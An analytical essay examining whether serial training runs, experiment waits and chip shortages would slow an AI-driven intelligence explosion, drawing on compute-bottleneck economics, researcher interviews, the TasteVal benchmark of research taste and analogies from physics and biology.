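Adding chips can speed up training because they can share the work on a batch. If a batch contains 20 million tokens, 1,000 chips can process 20,000 each. The chips must then combine their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each chip must receive about two numbers for every number the group combines, however many chips take part. Engineers can also split individual layers across chips or give different layers to different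 chips, but the chips then have to exchange more data.

Larger batches let a training run use more chips, and at first they also reduce the number of updates it needs. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of which way to change the parameters, so each update can be larger. Once the estimate is reliable, doubling the batch barely reduces the number of updates, so the extra chips save hardly any time.

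Suppose, as a rough example, that a company spends 90 days training a model on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 20 million. That takes a million updates, or one every 7.8 seconds. An update can't take less time than one pass through the layers and back. For a model with 100 layers on Nvidia's A100 chips, the multiplications alone take about 40 milliseconds, using the speeds from Erdil's estimate of how fast models write. If exchanging results brings the minimum to a tenth of a second, about 28 hours of the 90-day run are serial in this strict sense.

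In this example, the run lasts three months because the company has too few chips. With ten times as many, it could finish in about nine days. Getting close to the 28-hour minimum would take nearly 80 times as many, even if no chip sat idle. The company can't buy that many during a software-driven explosion, because the stock of chips is roughly fixed. But it could approach the minimum by making training more efficient, so the serial minimum would leave room for a large speed-up.

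The minimum grows with the size of the run, since larger models tend to have more layers and train on more text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month run with most current technology, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data above about 10^28 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), about a hundred times the largest run when they wrote. At about 10^31 operations, delays alone fill the three months, and adding chips can't make the run any larger. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* describes this latency wall as "a sort of 'speed limit'".

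Faster chips and connections shorten these delays because they shorten every update. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better connections to allow runs no more than about 100 times larger. To go further, researchers would have to find ways to use much bigger batches or build models with fewer, wider layers. Both would turn sequential work into parallel work, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think finding such methods may be quite difficult, and their calculation assumes that models continue to resemble today's.

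### Ways round a long training run

More efficient training can shorten a run without new chips, but not every efficiency gain reduces the number of steps that must happen in sequence. If a model can learn the same amount from half as much text, the company can skip half the updates. A new design that halves the arithmetic per token still needs every update, and each update still has to pass through the same number of layers, so the design saves time only while the company is short of chips.

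Another workaround is to keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. After the main training run, developers improve a model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning it on examples and rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could repeatedly post-train the same model, although they say it is unclear how far this could go. According to Epoch AI, GPT‑5 used less training compute than GPT‑4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI thought GPT‑6 would probably not follow that pattern, so companies may alternate between improving an existing model and training a larger one.

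Post-training also has serial steps. A model that learns from attempts at long tasks writes each attempt one token at a time, and must finish it before anyone can score it. Suppose each attempt takes 500,000 tokens and the training needs 1,000 rounds of attempts, one after another. The writing takes about 107 days at 54 tokens per second, and about eight days at 750. Faster chips therefore shorten this kind of training as well as an AI researcher's thinking. Developers can also start the next attempts before the previous update is complete, but the model then learns from the behaviour of a slightly older version of itself.

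Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay an explosion. It starts from a guess that software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model faster. The pace of the cycle then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

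In this calculation, training times shrink gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also considers a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over research when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today but training runs are still long. The table shows how many months it takes for software quality to become infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
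|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, a much larger effect than 20%. Part of that delay comes from having less computing power for research, because the company spends half of its computing power on training in the version with retraining and none in the version without it. In the model, the company can continuously add training to an existing system, so a company that had to start from scratch each time could face a longer delay.

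Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when it begins, unless post-training and cheaper operation alone bring large gains. Its note, which it describes as rough, adds that retraining could delay an explosion much more if developers can't spread training across enough chips. The 28-hour example suggests they would have considerable room to spread runs of today's size across more chips.

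### Waits in software, chip design and chip production

Training runs look short compared with the delays in improving and producing hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or, with the help of robots, build more chip factories and produce more chips. For each loop, they estimate the typical delay and the chance that progress would accelerate if AI ran that loop together with any faster ones.

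| Loop | Main wait | Chance of accelerating progress, including the faster loops |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, much less for post-training | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make enough chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% |

The wait for new chips depends mostly on how long it takes to make enough of them. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled roughly every 12 months. A company could equip its own largest training run sooner by taking a bigger share of the new chips.

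The software loop has the shortest wait but is the least likely to accelerate by itself. If it ran out of improvements, progress would depend on the hardware loops, where the waits are several times longer. So an explosion could begin within months and later slow to the pace at which factories can be built, or it could begin only after hardware had improved. The percentages are judgements based on historical returns to research and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten all these waits, for instance by finding quicker ways to build factories.

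### A shortage of chips is different from a serial wait

Researchers waiting for experiments may be short of chips, or they may be running experiments that must happen in sequence. Suppose a team wants to run ten independent experiments, each of which takes a day using all its chips. The work takes ten days, and with twice the chips it would take five. If instead each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, and each takes a full day however many chips the team uses, doubling the chips saves no time. Only the second kind of wait is serial, but a log that records just ten days of waiting doesn't show which kind it was.

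Economists have studied the shortage of chips more than the wait for steps that must happen in sequence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company uses about 2% more computing power per employee. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits what the company can do. In that case, a huge AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips could speed up progress only to some maximum pace, unless ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

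Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek over various periods between 2014 and 2024. They combined estimates of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used in training, then fitted two models. In the baseline model, the inputs to research are labour and raw computing power. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which would allow an explosion if the returns to research are high enough. The other model replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-scale experiments.

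The two models give different results because computing power became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while frontier experiments became more expensive. The largest AI models grew so quickly that the cost of running one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages.

The data aren't enough to tell which model is right, and the frontier-experiments estimate depends on a weak assumption. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same in every year and at every company. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

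Neither estimate measures time. If σ were 2.58, researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments that need less compute, but they might still have to run them one after another. If σ were zero, chips would limit progress even if every experiment could run at the same time.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considered the same objection a few months earlier. It uses the same standard economic formula as Whitfill and Wu to calculate how fast software progress could become with unlimited AI labour and today's chips. The calculation assumes that labour and computing power have equal weight, and its result depends heavily on σ.

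| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | about 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

An earlier essay from Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a looser limit. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by several powers of ten. Their data also describe companies hiring more workers and don't cover workers who think faster or better. Over longer periods, companies find new ways to use an abundant input, and fast AI systems might do this in weeks. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment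 needs, so the number of experiments can grow even with a fixed stock of chips.

That last argument fails if only experiments near the frontier are useful, because more efficient algorithms also make the frontier model larger. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Researchers can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithms have continued to improve. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, since a shortage that severe should have slowed progress. It is weaker evidence against a σ around 0.7, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period and may have compensated. The drop in near-frontier experiments also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant.

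Forethought's guess amounts to a σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would hardly affect the early part of an explosion but could stop it later. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large explosion, in which software alone multiplies effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### What AI researchers name as the constraint

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. Most of the five said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on how much AI research sped up.

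Their numerical answers differ widely. We can use Amdahl's law to convert their estimates for a single past project into a rough figure for how much of it was waiting, assuming everything except waiting became 30 times faster and the waits stayed the same.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Implied share of time spent waiting | Time for future progress that would otherwise take longer |
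|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | about 66% | 10 years in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 7% to 48% | 5 years in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 6% to 10% or less | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | about 7% | 10 years in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | none given | | 10 years in 1 or 2 |

The implied shares of time spent waiting range from less than a tenth to two-thirds. They may be too low, since several of the researchers expected AI to shorten the waits too, by eliminating bugs or running experiments at smaller scales. Researcher 4 thought that a project would go ten times as fast but that ten years of progress would still take three or four years, so something besides project length must have limited the long-run estimate. The interviewers found the five researchers through their professional networks, and a sample that small and selective can't establish an average. All five also stressed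 how uncertain they were.

Some of the differences may arise because people had different kinds of projects in mind. The interviewees said that for small experiments, writing the code usually takes longer than running it. Large experiments have fewer coding delays, partly because researchers have already removed most bugs in smaller tests, so running time matters more. A team that could learn what it needs from small experiments would therefore gain much more from fast AI programmers than a team that has to test every idea at scale. One interviewee's example of an idea that needs large-scale testing was learning from human feedback, which may not improve models as small as GPT‑2 even though it works well with GPT‑4.

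"Running time" also combines waiting for chips with waiting for experiments to finish. One researcher said that experiments were already queuing because of a shortage of chips. Forethought lists limited computing power and the time experiments take as separate bottlenecks, but the interviewers did not ask how much each contributed.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews, held in 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. It does not list waiting among the possible constraints. Computing power came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. One participant called human time a major constraint that would disappear once models could judge their own answers. Researchers often distinguished having good ideas from carrying them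 out, and many expected AI to have more difficulty with the ideas.

Waiting could still be important despite this result. Field and colleagues asked open questions, mainly about risks and policy, and one person sorted the answers into categories. A researcher who says "compute" might mean too few chips or a training run that takes three months. The interviews do show that researchers think of chips more readily than of the order of experiments.

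Epoch AI's 2024 *Interviewing AI Researchers on Automation of AI R&D* gives a better idea of how researchers spend the remaining time. Participants described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took much longer. Coding and debugging are the tasks AI has since learned to do best, so waiting should now take up a larger share of each project.

### More AI-written code, but not yet an explosion

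Anthropic's figures are early evidence of what happens when coding takes up less of research. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with little supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% five months later. Yet Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They also judge that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

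We would expect this gap if something other than writing code limits research, but long waits for experiments aren't needed to explain it. Suppose coding took 40% of a project's time and AI now writes 80% of the code instantly. The project takes 32% less time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. If people spend a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's code, the speed-up falls to about 1.3 times, even in a project with no training runs.

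A shortage of chips would have a similar effect. If experiments were already queuing, faster coding would only make the queue longer. Some of the new code may also be for projects nobody would have attempted before, so an 80% share doesn't mean that AI took over 80% of the old work. The 26% figure is also recent, and research that AI did in August may not affect a released model until someone has trained and tested that model, so part of the expected speed-up could be still to come. This step has to happen in sequence, but waiting for it would delay the gains without necessarily reducing them.

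The companies could tell these explanations apart using records they probably already keep of how long each project's experiments queued for chips, how long they ran, and how long finished results or code waited for a person. They could also give some randomly chosen projects twice as many chips. If those projects finished sooner than the others, a shortage of chips had been slowing them down. If they didn't, the records would show whether the time went into experiments that more chips couldn't shorten or into waiting for someone to review the work.

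## Whether better judgement can replace experiments

Faster thinking alone does not shorten the wait for experiments to finish, so people who expect a very fast intelligence explosion also count on better judgement to make experiments fewer and shorter.

### Working on the wait

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares make this argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept the arithmetic of Amdahl's law but don't think the waits have to stay as long as they are. They argue that minds running at 10,000 times human speed would notice that they were mostly waiting for results and would work on waiting less. Such minds think so fast that they could do a great deal of thinking to save one test.

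Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to do this. The AI examples and the limits in the table are illustrations added here.

| Method | Example in AI research | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse old data | Predict a run's result from the logs of earlier runs, and skip it if the answer is clear | The new idea may be unlike anything in the logs |
| Find a quicker test | Train a small model for an hour instead of a large one for a month | Some effects appear only in large models |
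| Run many rough tests at once | Train 50 small models with different random starting values and average the results | Averaging removes noise, but not an error that all 50 share |
| Combine tests | Change several training settings in one set of runs and separate the effects afterwards | The changes may affect one another |
| Build faster apparatus | Write software that trains models faster and starts the next run by itself | Building it takes time too |
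| Prepare for every outcome | Write the code for each possible follow-up before the result arrives | The possibilities multiply with every step |

Interactions between changes can be large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold increase in training efficiency, but the measured increase from combining them was 7.9-fold. A researcher who tests changes separately can therefore badly misjudge their combined effect, but needs more than a test of the combination to learn which changes mattered.

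Some of these methods save time by using more chips, which is a poor trade-off in a software-driven explosion because chips are already scarce. Reusing old results and finding smaller tests save both time and chips, so the argument depends mostly on how well those two methods work.

### Einstein, the genome and space probes

The main historical example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, when they photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and measured how far the sun had bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as an eight-year wait, but say the wait held up no real progress. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Scientists gave it little credit for this because the data were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think people need to discount older data only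 because they are prone to bias and cheating.

The dates complicate the case. Einstein finished the theory in late 1915, so the eight years must start in 1911, when he published an early calculation of how far the sun would bend starlight. His figure was half the correct one. Rain and war ruined expeditions to photograph eclipses in 1912 and 1914, and a successful one would have contradicted him. He reached the right value by working on the theory, without any new measurement of starlight, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But anyone who had relied on his judgement in 1911 instead of testing it would have accepted the wrong figure.

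In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where to find Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing an unseen planet close to the sun, but no such planet exists. He drew both inferences from old data, and astronomers could tell which was right only by looking for the planets. Einstein is a famous example because he turned out to be correct, so his case can't show how often people who reason this well are wrong.

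Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested relativity in under a day by comparing clocks on satellites, but this leaves out the decades it took to develop rockets. They also say that engineers gave the first GPS satellites two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not, so that the satellites would work either way. Preparing for every outcome is sensible when there are only two, but each further uncertainty multiplies the number of versions needed. The number of experiments multiplies in the same way when a team tries to run follow-up experiments in advance.

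Researchers on the Human Genome Project removed bottlenecks as they went. They expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping took place in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. Even so, the project took 13 years, most of which passed before the faster methods were ready. It is weak evidence about experiments that depend on one another, because laboratories can read different stretches of a genome at the same time. It is also a single success, chosen after its outcome was known, and many large projects finish late.

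Space probes are better evidence, because they show how engineers behave when trials are expensive. Software developers often write something that half works, see where it fails and fix it. Engineers can't do that with a probe millions of kilometres away, so they think for much longer before the launch. They also fit general-purpose instruments that can be controlled from Earth, so that scientists can try a new idea without building another spacecraft. Here, more thought does replace trials. But the engineers can calculate orbits extremely precisely, and they test the parts on the ground first. AI developers have no theory that predicts the effect of a new training method nearly as well.

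### Measuring research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experimental time good judgement saves in AI research. It tested research taste only on problems that somebody else had chosen.

In each of their eight tasks, the researcher tries to get the best possible result on an open-ended problem, such as selecting training data, training a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one they did not use. In that task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens for training a small model from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages.

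The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. The first model then reads the report and decides what to try next. It has one Nvidia H100 chip, which it can use for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period. Experiments run one at a time, and only the hours when the chip is busy count towards the 40, so the model can think between experiments without using up its chip time.

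Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits and with the same coding model, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach their final score and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

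The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every three months. If a multiplier of 2.3 applied to the earlier hypothetical project, the 400 hours of waiting would shrink to about 174. If thinking were also 100 times faster, the project would go about 5.6 times as fast as a human researcher's, compared with 2.5 times if the waits stayed the same.

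Models' final scores relative to experts' have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress on a task slows once the easy gains are gone. If an expert gets most of the way in 10 hours and spends another 30 on a small further improvement, a slightly better model might pass the expert's final score after 10 hours. It would then get a multiplier of 4 for a small difference in results. So the three-month doubling shows that models are getting much faster at reaching results that people can also reach. An intelligence explosion would need results beyond those, so the slower trend seems more relevant to it.

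One experiment bears on Hutter's question of what a fast mind gains by thinking longer about the same observations. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It searched more of the literature, made numerical predictions of results and wrote down when it would abandon a run. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. By Chan and colleagues' central estimate, 200,000 tokens is also less than half a working day, far less than the years of thought that a fast machine could fit into a training run.

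They also tested directly whether models can predict an experiment's result well enough to skip it. For each of 1,173 experiments, models were given its description and the scores of earlier experiments, and had to predict its score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by around October 2030. Prediction can already replace some experiments, but a researcher who relied on it alone would often be wrong.

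The models still had weaknesses in judgement. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with different random starting values, so it could mistake luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn found no structurally new component in the 540 final submissions they classified, or in about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. But the human submissions didn't contain one either, which suggests that 40 hours on one chip gives anyone little chance to invent something new.

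### From one chip to a frontier model

Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. The probability that better taste alone could produce ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Their tasks run on a single chip and usually take less than ten minutes to score, whereas frontier research uses far more chips and often has no reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

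They tried the same exercise with an economic model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current effect at 9%. Adding the TasteVal trend could be enough to close the gap, but only if AI ran all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could keep accelerating on its own only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

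Small experiments can miss large improvements, and this is the most serious reason for caution. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

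The larger of the two changes was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from an older kind of network, the LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the gain was about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. The other change was a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training text. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct, counted in doublings.

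A researcher who runs only quick tests could therefore reject the most valuable ideas. Suppose one change doubles efficiency at every scale, while another improves it by 10% in a small model and tenfold in a large one. Testing both on a small model would favour the first, even though the second is better for large models. Gundlach and colleagues note that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better. An AI could do very well on TasteVal without being able to find such algorithms.

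But their own method partly answers this problem. They trained models with at most 29 million parameters, measured how the transformer's advantage changed with size, and projected the trend to much larger runs. A good researcher can likewise learn something about large models from a series of small ones. It is less clear how reliable such projections are. Theirs are sensitive to small errors in the measured trend, and they did not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that direct evidence would require comparing the gains at several fixed training budgets, and leaves that to future work.

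The first rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text shows how such a projection can fail. Researchers derived it in 2020 from experiments on small models, and it recommended too little training text for large ones. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of those models, and partly to leaving some parameters out of the count and giving every run an initial training phase of the same length. More careful thought might have caught the last two mistakes without larger experiments, so better judgement could have reduced the error but probably not removed it.

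### Where judgement comes from

An AI system has to learn research taste largely from experience with experiments. If that experience takes months to collect, the system will have to go through the same kind of delay that better judgement was supposed to avoid.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, makes this case in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026). AI development draws on many skills that people learn through practice, from designing experiments to running large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies nobody has done yet. Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that many such delays could lengthen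 an intelligence explosion by several years.

Feedback is plentiful in some fields and scarce in others. The AI system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play against itself very quickly and the rules determined exactly who had won. Self-driving cars took decades because engineers had to learn from real roads and couldn't let the cars crash freely. Generated training data works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of coding. For messier work, according to Transformer, a model needs realistic examples to understand a situation, but it can't generate those examples until it understands the situation.

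Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than self-driving cars have needed. He expects AI researchers to find such a learning method quickly, and thinks a system that has learned to pick up many digital skills quickly would need only a little real-world data to learn the remaining skills. The example of the teenager is good evidence that people can learn to drive with few lessons, although they start with years of experience of moving around and watching traffic. But it doesn't show how long it would take to find a better learning method, and the search would presumably need its own training runs.

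AI research is well suited to learning judgement because its experiments are digital and leave complete records. One person sees only a small part of a company's experiments, while an AI system could learn from all of them. But part of what it learned would go out of date as new kinds of models behaved differently from the old ones, so it would still need new experiments.

Simulation helps AI research less obviously than it helps other sciences. Yudkowsky and Soares mention robots that AI systems learn to control, sometimes entirely in simulation. This works because engineers can model the physics of a moving robot accurately enough. A training run is already a computation, so simulating it exactly would take as much computing as running it. Researchers can save time only with an approximation, such as a smaller model or a formula fitted to earlier runs, and they have to know where the approximation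 stops working.

### Software, biology and clinical trials

How much judgement can save depends on what the remaining steps are. The economic model by Jones gives a way to calculate this. He treats research as many tasks, with r standing for how much of a task gets done, and takes progress to be proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

The exponent θ sets how strong the bottlenecks are. At θ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, so speed at one task makes up for slowness at another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and slow tasks hold back overall progress. Jones cites estimates of θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about −1. Those estimates come from teams of people, so they may not apply to machines.

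He assumes that machines of all kinds, including laboratory instruments, take a third of the research budget today. The middle column shows how much faster research could get if machines became infinitely good at everything they do. The last column is an additional calculation for the case where the remaining tasks can't use extra money.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up in Jones's model | Maximum if extra money can't speed up the remaining tasks |
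|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

The figures in the middle column are the squares of those in the last column. With 90% of human tasks automated, the remaining tasks originally took a fifteenth of the budget. If everything else took no time or money, research would go 15 times faster, and spending the whole budget on the remaining tasks would make them another 15 times faster. A company can do this if the remaining work needs more staff, but not if it is a sequence of experiments that take the same time at any price. The last column is therefore the one that applies to serial waits.

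Jones expects an enormous acceleration in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. Progress in drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly, because so much of the work is experimental. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also expect the gains to differ between fields and between stages of research. They say tools such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold help more with design than AI so far helps with finding good questions. AI research is somewhere between mathematics and drug development, because it produces software but relies on experiments that can take months and use thousands of chips.

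Biology shows that judgement can matter a lot even where experiments are slow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques, drive more than half of progress in biology. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He concludes that cleverer researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. CRISPR, like Einstein's theory, is a success chosen with hindsight, and researchers in the 1980s would have had many other curiosities to investigate that led nowhere. But the example suggests that some of the delay in biology comes from waiting for somebody to have the idea.

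Amodei still expects serial steps to limit the speed of progress, because researchers need several rounds of experiments to learn what they can't deduce. He thinks a century of progress is possible in five to ten years, but is very sceptical that it could happen in one year. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because many discoveries don't depend on one another. If a discovery takes ten rounds of six months each, it takes at least five years, but biologists with enough laboratories could make a thousand such discoveries in the same five years.

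Better judgement before a clinical trial can shorten the trial itself. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to see any effect. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients for the same certainty. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, and he expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish.

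A trial to find out whether a treatment makes people live longer takes decades, even if researchers find the right patients faster. Amodei hopes for a measurable sign of ageing that could replace the long wait, much as a small model replaces a large one in AI experiments. Researchers would still have to establish that the sign predicts how long people live. AI researchers can do that kind of check much sooner, because companies train large models anyway and can see every few months whether their small tests predicted the results.
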